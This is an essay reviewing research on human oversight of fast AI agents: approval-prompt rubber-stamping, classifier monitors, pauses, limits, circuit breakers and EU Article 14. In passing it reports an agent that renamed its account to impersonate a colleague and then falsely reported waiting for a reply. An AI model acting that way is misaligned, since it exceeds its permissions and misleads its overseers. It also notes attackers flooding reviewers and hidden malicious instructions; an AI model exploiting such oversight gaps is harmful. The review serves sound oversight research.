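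A high approval rate is much weaker evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. A perfect overseer would approve 99.5% of them, almost as many as a rubber-stamper, who would approve them all. An overseer who approved 97% would have refused at least 25 harmless actions. The approval rate also misses supervision by people who let agents act without approval but interrupt them when needed. The Singapore Consensus cites usage data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users do both more often.

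A person who approves an action the agent shouldn't have proposed isn't always rubber-stamping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Of the 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Many of those who allowed the call probably thought it was a good idea.

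### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

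Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Early in a session, about 17% refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved, and its success didn't depend on the session's length. Testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed.

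| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding human review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

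The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The missed commands were probably harder for people to recognize too.

People might add more if they saw only the few actions that the software was unsure about, which this study didn't test. They may also be better than the software at judging what they themselves meant. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. When it missed one, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't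 necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user would know whether they had meant to allow that, but only if they read the approval prompt.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default in its product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. But the earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain much of the result.

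A more serious problem is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone who approves a destructive command in a test environment loses nothing and may reasonably assume there is nothing valuable to destroy. Developers with a live database would probably refuse more often. But people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, and these testers still approved most of the dangerous commands.

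The decline over a session, from 17% to 5%, is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who click fastest also get through the most prompts, so some of the drop may occur because fast clickers make up more of the group that reaches the fiftieth prompt, rather than because people change after fifty prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

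In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

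So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers would catch at work. The broader finding is that most people will approve an obviously dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. That seems credible to me, but only because research on warnings and rare events supports it.

### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. This suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual steps. A user can compare a plan with what they want without knowing what each command does. Plans also come up less often, and changing one before the work begins takes little effort.

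There are other explanations, though. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger in it. Agents may also propose unsuitable plans more often than unsuitable commands, especially if the commands carry out a plan the user has already corrected. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and file edits come with the most information, while most prompts for commands show only the raw command on a single line. And people who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with.

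The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch dangerous steps. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to show some people a dangerous step within a plan and show others the same step in a single prompt. No published study appears to have done this. Approving a good plan also gives limited protection if the agent departs from it.

However, a prompt for a single action can show more of the agent's purpose. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file's name looks ordinary, so the prompt alone gives no reason to refuse. The researchers compared four versions of such prompts, with 20 people using each.

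| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

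Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either of the last two versions.

Participants took at least twice as long to answer the fullest prompts as they did to answer the short description. It would be hard to keep spending that much time on each prompt if an agent asked for hundreds of approvals a day. The participants also had good reason to stay alert, because half of the actions were harmful.

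### Familiar prompts and rare dangers

People respond less to something as it repeats, which psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports that brain responses to security warnings also weaken with repetition.

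*When information security depends on font size* notes that people can be habituated even to a warning they have never seen before, when it resembles familiar notifications. In the earlier example, the prompt to delete the billing folder would usually have the same layout and buttons as the fifty harmless prompts before it, so the developer may respond to it the same way.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, but it occurs even in people who make every decision themselves.

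*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes such misses mainly to a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. A calculation shows why people might require more. Suppose 80% of harmful commands look suspicious, and so do 5% of harmless ones. If half of all commands are harmful, a suspicious one is harmful 94% of the time. If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, the figure is 1.6%. A developer who investigates suspicious commands will then find that nearly all of them are harmless, and may learn to approve them.

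This lesson is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. But when a wrong approval is 1,800 times as bad as a wrong refusal, as in the earlier deletion example, even a 1.6% chance of harm is a good reason to refuse.

Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. They were searching images rather than reading commands, so the exact percentages don't apply to approvals. But the approval experiments show a similar pattern. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones when these made up seven of 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands when there was one per session. The two studies also differed in their participants and in how serious the actions were.

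Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51.1% of those images, and majority votes among seven people appeared to do slightly worse. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss a danger, a majority probably will too. Letting a single refusal block an action would catch more dangers but also block more harmless actions.

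### More prompts, less protection?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that when a company responds to a missed danger by asking for approval more often, this can backfire because human attention is limited. In its hypothetical example, one reviewer answers five requests and reads them all, while another approves a malicious action because it comes after about 300 routine ones. The Singapore Consensus notes that attackers could exploit this limit by flooding a reviewer with requests.

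One of Yan's results complicates this plausible argument. Yan asked another group of 35 participants to set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

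The rules removed some prompts that careful people would have refused, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even counting the actions that rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. People may have felt protected by the rules they had written. The experiment shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue, though, so it doesn't show what fewer prompts would do over a full working day.

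### When is it reasonable not to check?

The earlier calculation about checking deletions assumed that a check catches every harmful action. Real checks miss some, so a check is worthwhile only if

$$p \times k \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *k* is the chance that checking would catch the harm, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the check.

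Suppose a coding agent asks to run a program's tests. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, which would take ten minutes to repair. With Hossain and colleagues' short description, people caught 45% of harmful actions and took about 16 seconds per decision. The check would then save an average of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.45 \times 600 \approx 0.03 \text{ seconds}$$

That is about one six-hundredth of what it costs, so the developer should skip it.

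Now suppose the agent asks to delete a folder. One deletion in 100 is harmful, and repairing the damage takes five hours, or 18,000 seconds. The same check would save

$$\frac{1}{100} \times 0.45 \times 18{,}000 = 81 \text{ seconds}$$

This is well worth the 16 seconds it takes. The prompt that shows consequences takes 33 seconds but is even better, because people caught 76% of harmful actions with it. That prompt would save about 136 seconds.

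Habituation can reverse this result. If a tired developer's check catches only 5% of harmful deletions, it saves nine seconds but still takes 16. The developer can then reasonably skip it, although the deletion is as dangerous as before. The remedy is a better check or a fresh reviewer, since telling the developer to keep doing the same check would waste time.

The formula's result also depends on whose losses it includes. The developer spends the 16 seconds, but customers and colleagues may suffer most of the damage. Refusing can also create more work. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another way to do the task after a refusal, which may produce another prompt.

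Spacing out the checks can make them less burdensome. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time spent confirming an agent's work and repairing its mistakes. In a test with 48 people, this cut the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. One participant in an earlier interview said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." But the model assumes that users can correct an error and redo the work, so it doesn't suit irreversible deletions.

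The formula also needs estimates of *p* and *L*, which a developer who doesn't know about the billing program will probably set too low.

### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

Rubber-stamping can also mean agreeing too readily with a machine's refusal. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, an American health insurer, that flagged claims when the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

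At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. They couldn't have read the patients' files, so nothing in a file could have changed their decision. Cigna disputed the report and said the software simply matched billing codes to speed up payment for routine procedures. Even if the software was usually right, the doctors' signatures added almost no protection against its errors.

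Slower review can fail too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. But human reviewers do sometimes stop an agent. In one case, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code despite an agent's attempts at persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* attributes that outcome partly to human vigilance.

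### Signs an organization can measure

Time per decision is the easiest sign of rubber-stamping to record. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they approved every action, and Hossain and colleagues' participants took 16 seconds with a short description. At a reading speed of 240 words per minute, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so a developer who approves it after two seconds probably hasn't read it all. That may be fine for a familiar test command, but not for a deletion. A long delay is weak evidence that the developer read the prompt carefully, since they may have been doing something else.

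The share of planted errors that an overseer catches is more informative. The test should be set up as in Anthropic's study, so that nothing harmful can run. The organization should also track refusals of harmless actions, because an overseer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. One person's score will be imprecise, so it makes sense to combine results across a team. For example, an overseer who catches four of 30 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 5% to 30%.

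Planted errors may improve people's performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students found more of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so practice at spotting dangerous deletions may not help people notice data leaks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. If planted errors make people more alert, they will also raise the measured catch rate above what it would be without them.

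Planting similar errors at random times during a session shows whether a team's scrutiny is fading. The number of refusals is harder to interpret, because an agent may make fewer bad proposals once the user has corrected it. If the team catches 40% of the planted errors in the first hour and 10% in the fourth, it needs shorter shifts or fewer approval prompts, even if its average catch rate looks acceptable.

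The sign of rubber-stamping most closely tied to projection is that approvers cannot say what an action will do. An organization could test for this with an occasional freeze probe, pausing the work just after someone approves a prompt and asking them what will happen. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82% with the prompt that showed consequences. A developer who answers "it will delete an old folder" has read the prompt but has not mentioned that the billing program will have nothing to read tonight. A developer who had foreseen that harm would presumably not have approved the deletion.

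## What can overseers foresee when single actions come too fast?

An overseer who can't predict an agent's next action may still be able to predict the range of things it could do. A developer might not know which folder a file-cleanup agent will delete next but be certain that it won't delete anything on the shared drive, because its account lacks permission.

The developer doesn't need to know the order of the agent's steps, just as when predicting its end result. But the prediction has to hold for every run until somebody changes the permissions, so the developer has to project much further ahead than a person watching the screen, who tries to foresee only a few steps.

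### From watching to planning

The idea of supervising a machine without following its movements is older than computer agents. A signal takes more than two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, so a person steering a robot there from Earth sees each mistake too late to correct it smoothly. In the 1960s, the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed what they called supervisory control, in which a person gives such a robot goals and the robot handles the movements itself.

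Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. For the cleaning agent, they would look like this:

1. **Plan.** The developer decides which disks need cleaning and finds out what uses them.
2. **Teach.** The developer writes the agent's instructions and sets its permissions.
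3. **Monitor.** The developer watches the agent work.
4. **Intervene.** The developer stops or corrects it.
5. **Learn.** The developer reads the record afterward and changes the instructions for next time.

Only monitoring and intervening have to happen while the agent works, so only they have to fit into the time budget. If a deletion becomes permanent in two seconds, a developer who needs 35 seconds to respond can do neither properly, but can still spend an afternoon planning. Baum and colleagues add that close monitoring defeats the purpose of an agent even when there is time for it, because a person who checks every action might as well approve every action.

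### Fixing the terms before a run

Baum and colleagues call their proposal anticipatory oversight. Their example is a secretary agent that sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. Before the agent starts, the group leader writes a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content and sets out what the agent should pursue and under what conditions.

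| Part of the agenda | What the group leader might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages and keep my calendar in order |
| Limits on authority | Never accept an invitation to travel |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists |
| Conditions for escalation | Ask me if a student's request conflicts with a deadline |

The considerations are needed because no set of strict rules will settle every case. They are reasons the agent has to weigh, and an exception can outweigh them. For example, a journalist's request might deserve a quick reply if the journalist is also a longtime collaborator.

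After the agent has worked for a while, the group leader inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent declines some meeting requests over a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they are turned down most often. The group leader can see this pattern only by looking at the week's refusals together. If the agenda doesn't say that students come first, the pattern shows that it needs to.

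The group leader therefore has to predict what kinds of requests will compete for their time, rather than how the agent will answer a particular student. This is easier for someone who knows the job. Inspection can also give overseers some of the practice they lose when they only monitor passively. Before opening the record, for example, the group leader could guess how many student requests the agent had declined, and then check.

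This is a philosophical account, and nobody has tested whether people who work this way prevent more harm. Baum and colleagues present it as an addition to real-time oversight, since a person steps back in during the run when the conditions for escalation are met. They think current agents probably don't meet its technical requirements, such as keeping a record that a person can realistically compare with the agenda. They conclude that high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight should wait.

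### Limits, undo and pauses

Limiting an agent's access is the simplest way to narrow the range of what it might do. Overseers need no time to respond to an action the agent can't take. Knight Capital's faulty trading software built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. The account had a $2 million limit, but it didn't work. At the software's average rate, a working limit would have stopped it in less than a second.

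Restricting a command doesn't always restrict its effect, though. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one. The developer has to consider every way to reach the same result. This is also a kind of projection, but it has no deadline.

Making actions reversible gives overseers more time. It can also remove the need to foresee the harm, if the agent's changes stay reversible until the harm becomes visible. In the earlier example, the agent moved the billing program's folder to a holding area that emptied after ten minutes. If the area kept folders for two days, the nightly billing run would fail before the deletion became permanent. The developer would only have to notice the failure and restore the folder, and customers would get their invoices a day late.

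Undoing an action helps less when the agent would repeat it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of cooperating agents. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Some effects also can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a user can restore a code repository, but a message the agent sent remains public.

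A forced pause before an irreversible step can give the overseer as much time as they need, and they only have to project the effects of the action in front of them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish an approval requirement, under which nothing happens until a person agrees, from a veto window, after which the action goes ahead unless someone objects. A veto window gives the overseer more time, but the time is still limited, so if the developer is asleep, the folder is deleted instead of staying in place until morning as it would under an approval requirement.

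Pausing only before irreversible steps takes much less of the developer's time than pausing before every step. Suppose an agent takes 720 steps an hour, one in a hundred is a deletion, and each review takes 33 seconds, as with the most informative prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. For each hour of the agent's work, the developer would spend about four minutes reviewing only the deletions, or 6.6 hours reviewing every step.

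The benefit of pauses depends on someone putting them in the right places, and there is little public information about where they are put. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Only six clearly described where a person or policy could stop the agent, and two clearly described how to recover from a mistake. Companies may have controls they haven't published, so we can't tell from these counts how common such pauses are.

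Reviewing a plan lets overseers see the first sign of trouble at the start of a run, when they may have plenty of time to act. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a good time to check. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and 37 of the 95 errors arose while the system was setting the scope of the task or choosing a plan or action. People also refuse plans far more often than single commands, but reviewing a plan requires them to project far ahead, and the agent may not follow the plan.

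### The cost of asking only sometimes

Escalation means handing selected cases to a person, either because the agent requests help or because software around it detects a warning sign. If the agent holds the action until the person responds, escalation works like a forced pause, but for cases nobody could list in advance. The overseer makes fewer decisions and can give each one more attention.

Few studies have measured the burden this adds. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that well-timed checks can save time overall. In 2025, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested Microsoft's Magentic-UI on difficult questions with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with help. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks and relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18%.

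These results are encouraging because they suggest an agent may need to ask few questions. But the helper was a language model, which doesn't get tired or take an hour to reply, and the test measured success rather than harm. A person who gets one question a day may also have forgotten what the agent is working on and need time to catch up.

Automated checks can help choose which cases people see. Their mistakes then determine what the overseer never gets a chance to judge.

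### How stock markets pause themselves

Stock exchanges have long dealt with actions too fast for anyone to follow. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers. The current market-wide rules depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A separate rule covers individual stocks.

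| What sets off the halt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| The index falls 7% | 15 minutes |
| The index falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| The index falls 20% | The rest of the day |
| A large company's stock stays at its price limit for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |

The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The price limits keep most large companies' stocks within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and this range widens near the close.

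These rules work without anyone having to predict a single trade. The exchange only has to foresee that prices might someday fall very quickly, and that people would then need time to find out why. Fifteen minutes is enough for a trader to read the news, call a colleague and switch off a faulty program.

It is harder to tell whether halts calm markets, because they happen on unusual days and nobody can see how the same day would have gone without one. In the flash crash of 2010, prices steadied after a pause of only five seconds. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index didn't go on to fall 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed trading. Its members had helped design and run the system, so they weren't neutral.

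China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it began halting trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day. Three days later it hit them again and closed about half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the system.

One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it locks them in, pushing prices toward the limit. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a 2024 theoretical model that a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it. The American limits are further apart, but China's second limit was only two percentage points below its first, which gave traders a strong reason to hurry when the market reopened.

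Halts can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the funds held baskets of stocks, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of its stocks weren't trading. Pausing one AI agent may similarly hold up other agents that need its results.

A rule of this kind might pause the cleaning agent for 15 minutes whenever it had removed ten folders. That would contain a runaway cleanup, but it wouldn't save the billing folder if the agent deleted that one first. Trading halts suit harm that builds up gradually, as it did at Knight, so a single irreversible action needs a pause before it happens. The agent might also behave differently near the limit, for instance by merging several folders into one so that deleting them counted only once.

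### What limits miss

Rules set in advance obviously can't cover everything, because nobody can think of everything. The billing folder is dangerous because the developer doesn't know that a program reads it. Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda doesn't have to be complete, because each inspection adds something to it. This is a good answer for the secretary agent, whose group leader can apologize to a student and find another time, but a poor one when the first mistake is irreparable. Even a known danger may remain after it is discovered, as when a second Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft ten days after the first had done so.

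It is better to list what the agent may do than what it may not. If the developer names 12 folders that the agent may delete, every folder nobody thought about stays safe. The drawback is that the agent will leave some useless folders behind. The developer could still list the billing folder by mistake, but would at least have to consider it by name.

Harm can also build up from steps that are all permitted. The secretary agent might forward a confidential, unpublished manuscript to one colleague, then another, each time for a good reason. After half a dozen emails, the manuscript is in wide circulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk in which a hijacked agent that gives financial or health advice could slowly steer a user's choices over many conversations without triggering safeguards that examine one exchange at a time.

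Trading halts suggest a partial answer because they respond to a cumulative total. The group leader could similarly require the agent to ask before it forwards the same manuscript a third time, but the leader would have to know beforehand that forwarded manuscripts were worth counting. Inspection can reveal patterns that nobody thought to count, though only after some of the harm has happened.

Escalation can also fail, because an agent may not realize it needs help. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

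Their paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

These runs all failed, so we can't tell from them how often agents ask for help when they should. But they are a good reason not to leave escalation to the agent's judgment alone. A timer could have alerted someone after ten turns without progress, and a rule could have required approval for any change to a user account. Neither depends on the agent noticing its mistake. However, such triggers can detect only what somebody can specify and measure, so a subtle misunderstanding may still go unreported.

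Finally, Baum and colleagues acknowledge that setting rules may create an illusion of control, because an organization can write agendas and file inspection reports without changing anything the agent does. A checklist would not detect this problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments, which take far more resources but measure whether oversight is effective.

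Baum and colleagues require that the agent's behavior change when the agenda changes. The group leader could test this fairly easily by adding a rule that favors students, then running the agent on a copy of last week's messages. If it declines the same meetings as before, the rule isn't working. Passing the test would show that writing rules into the agenda has some effect, but it wouldn't prove that they are the right rules.

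### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, which include some AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that cleans up an ordinary company server would probably not qualify. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article then lists what an overseer must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

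| Part of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean with a fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior | Know the conditions under which it is likely to fail |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Doubt a record that contains no problems |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Work out what a completed action has changed |
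| (d) | Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Keep it away from some tasks, and be able to undo its work |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt it without leaving a job half done |

Nothing on the list requires an overseer to predict the system's next action. The closest requirement is (a), but people can understand a system's limitations before it runs. The words "safe state" in (e) matter for agents because stopping one halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish.

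Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which already have their own EU safety rules.

All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, changed that schedule, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

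### Does oversight in advance satisfy the law?

No court has applied Article 14 to an agent, so for now there are only competing readings. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with the article. For example, inspecting the agent's record would help an overseer meet requirement (a), and revising the agenda and setting conditions for escalation would help with (d) and (e). They don't match any part of their proposal to (b), which concerns the tendency to rely on the system too much. This omission matters because a person could come to trust a weekly summary as readily as an approval prompt.

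*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring that someone be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present. On this reading, a group leader could comply while out of the office, as long as they could still stop the agent and overturn its decisions. The paper also warns that a regulator can't verify this ability any better than a client can.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission discussion platform, takes the opposite view, though it doesn't speak for the Commission. It argues that for agents, the duty has to apply to each action, because a system can pass every check before it goes into use and still do harm through a series of tool calls that each look innocent. This is a fair criticism of companies that treat oversight as finished once they have installed a dashboard. But if the duty means that a person must review every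 action, it would rule out most fast agents, and Article 14 itself says that oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. That person influences every future stop but cannot change a particular stop as it happens. Baum and Laux hold that only real-time oversight can change a given decision, and that the law requires overseers to have a real ability to intervene, not just a formal role.

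The text seems to support combining limits set in advance with the power to stop the system. Article 14 allows measures that a provider builds in before selling the system, and a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override. So limits set in advance clearly count toward compliance. But Article 14 also refers to the period when the system is in use, and requires that people be able to stop it. Rules would therefore probably fall short if nobody revisited them and nobody could stop the agent. If a deletion takes two seconds, the limits would have to prevent the harm, and the power to stop the agent would guard against further harm.

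*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that a provider's basic task is to list all of the agent's external actions, which amounts to projecting its range of behavior. It concludes that high-risk agents can't currently comply if their behavior drifts untraceably. With such drift, a complete list may become wrong without the overseer being able to tell.
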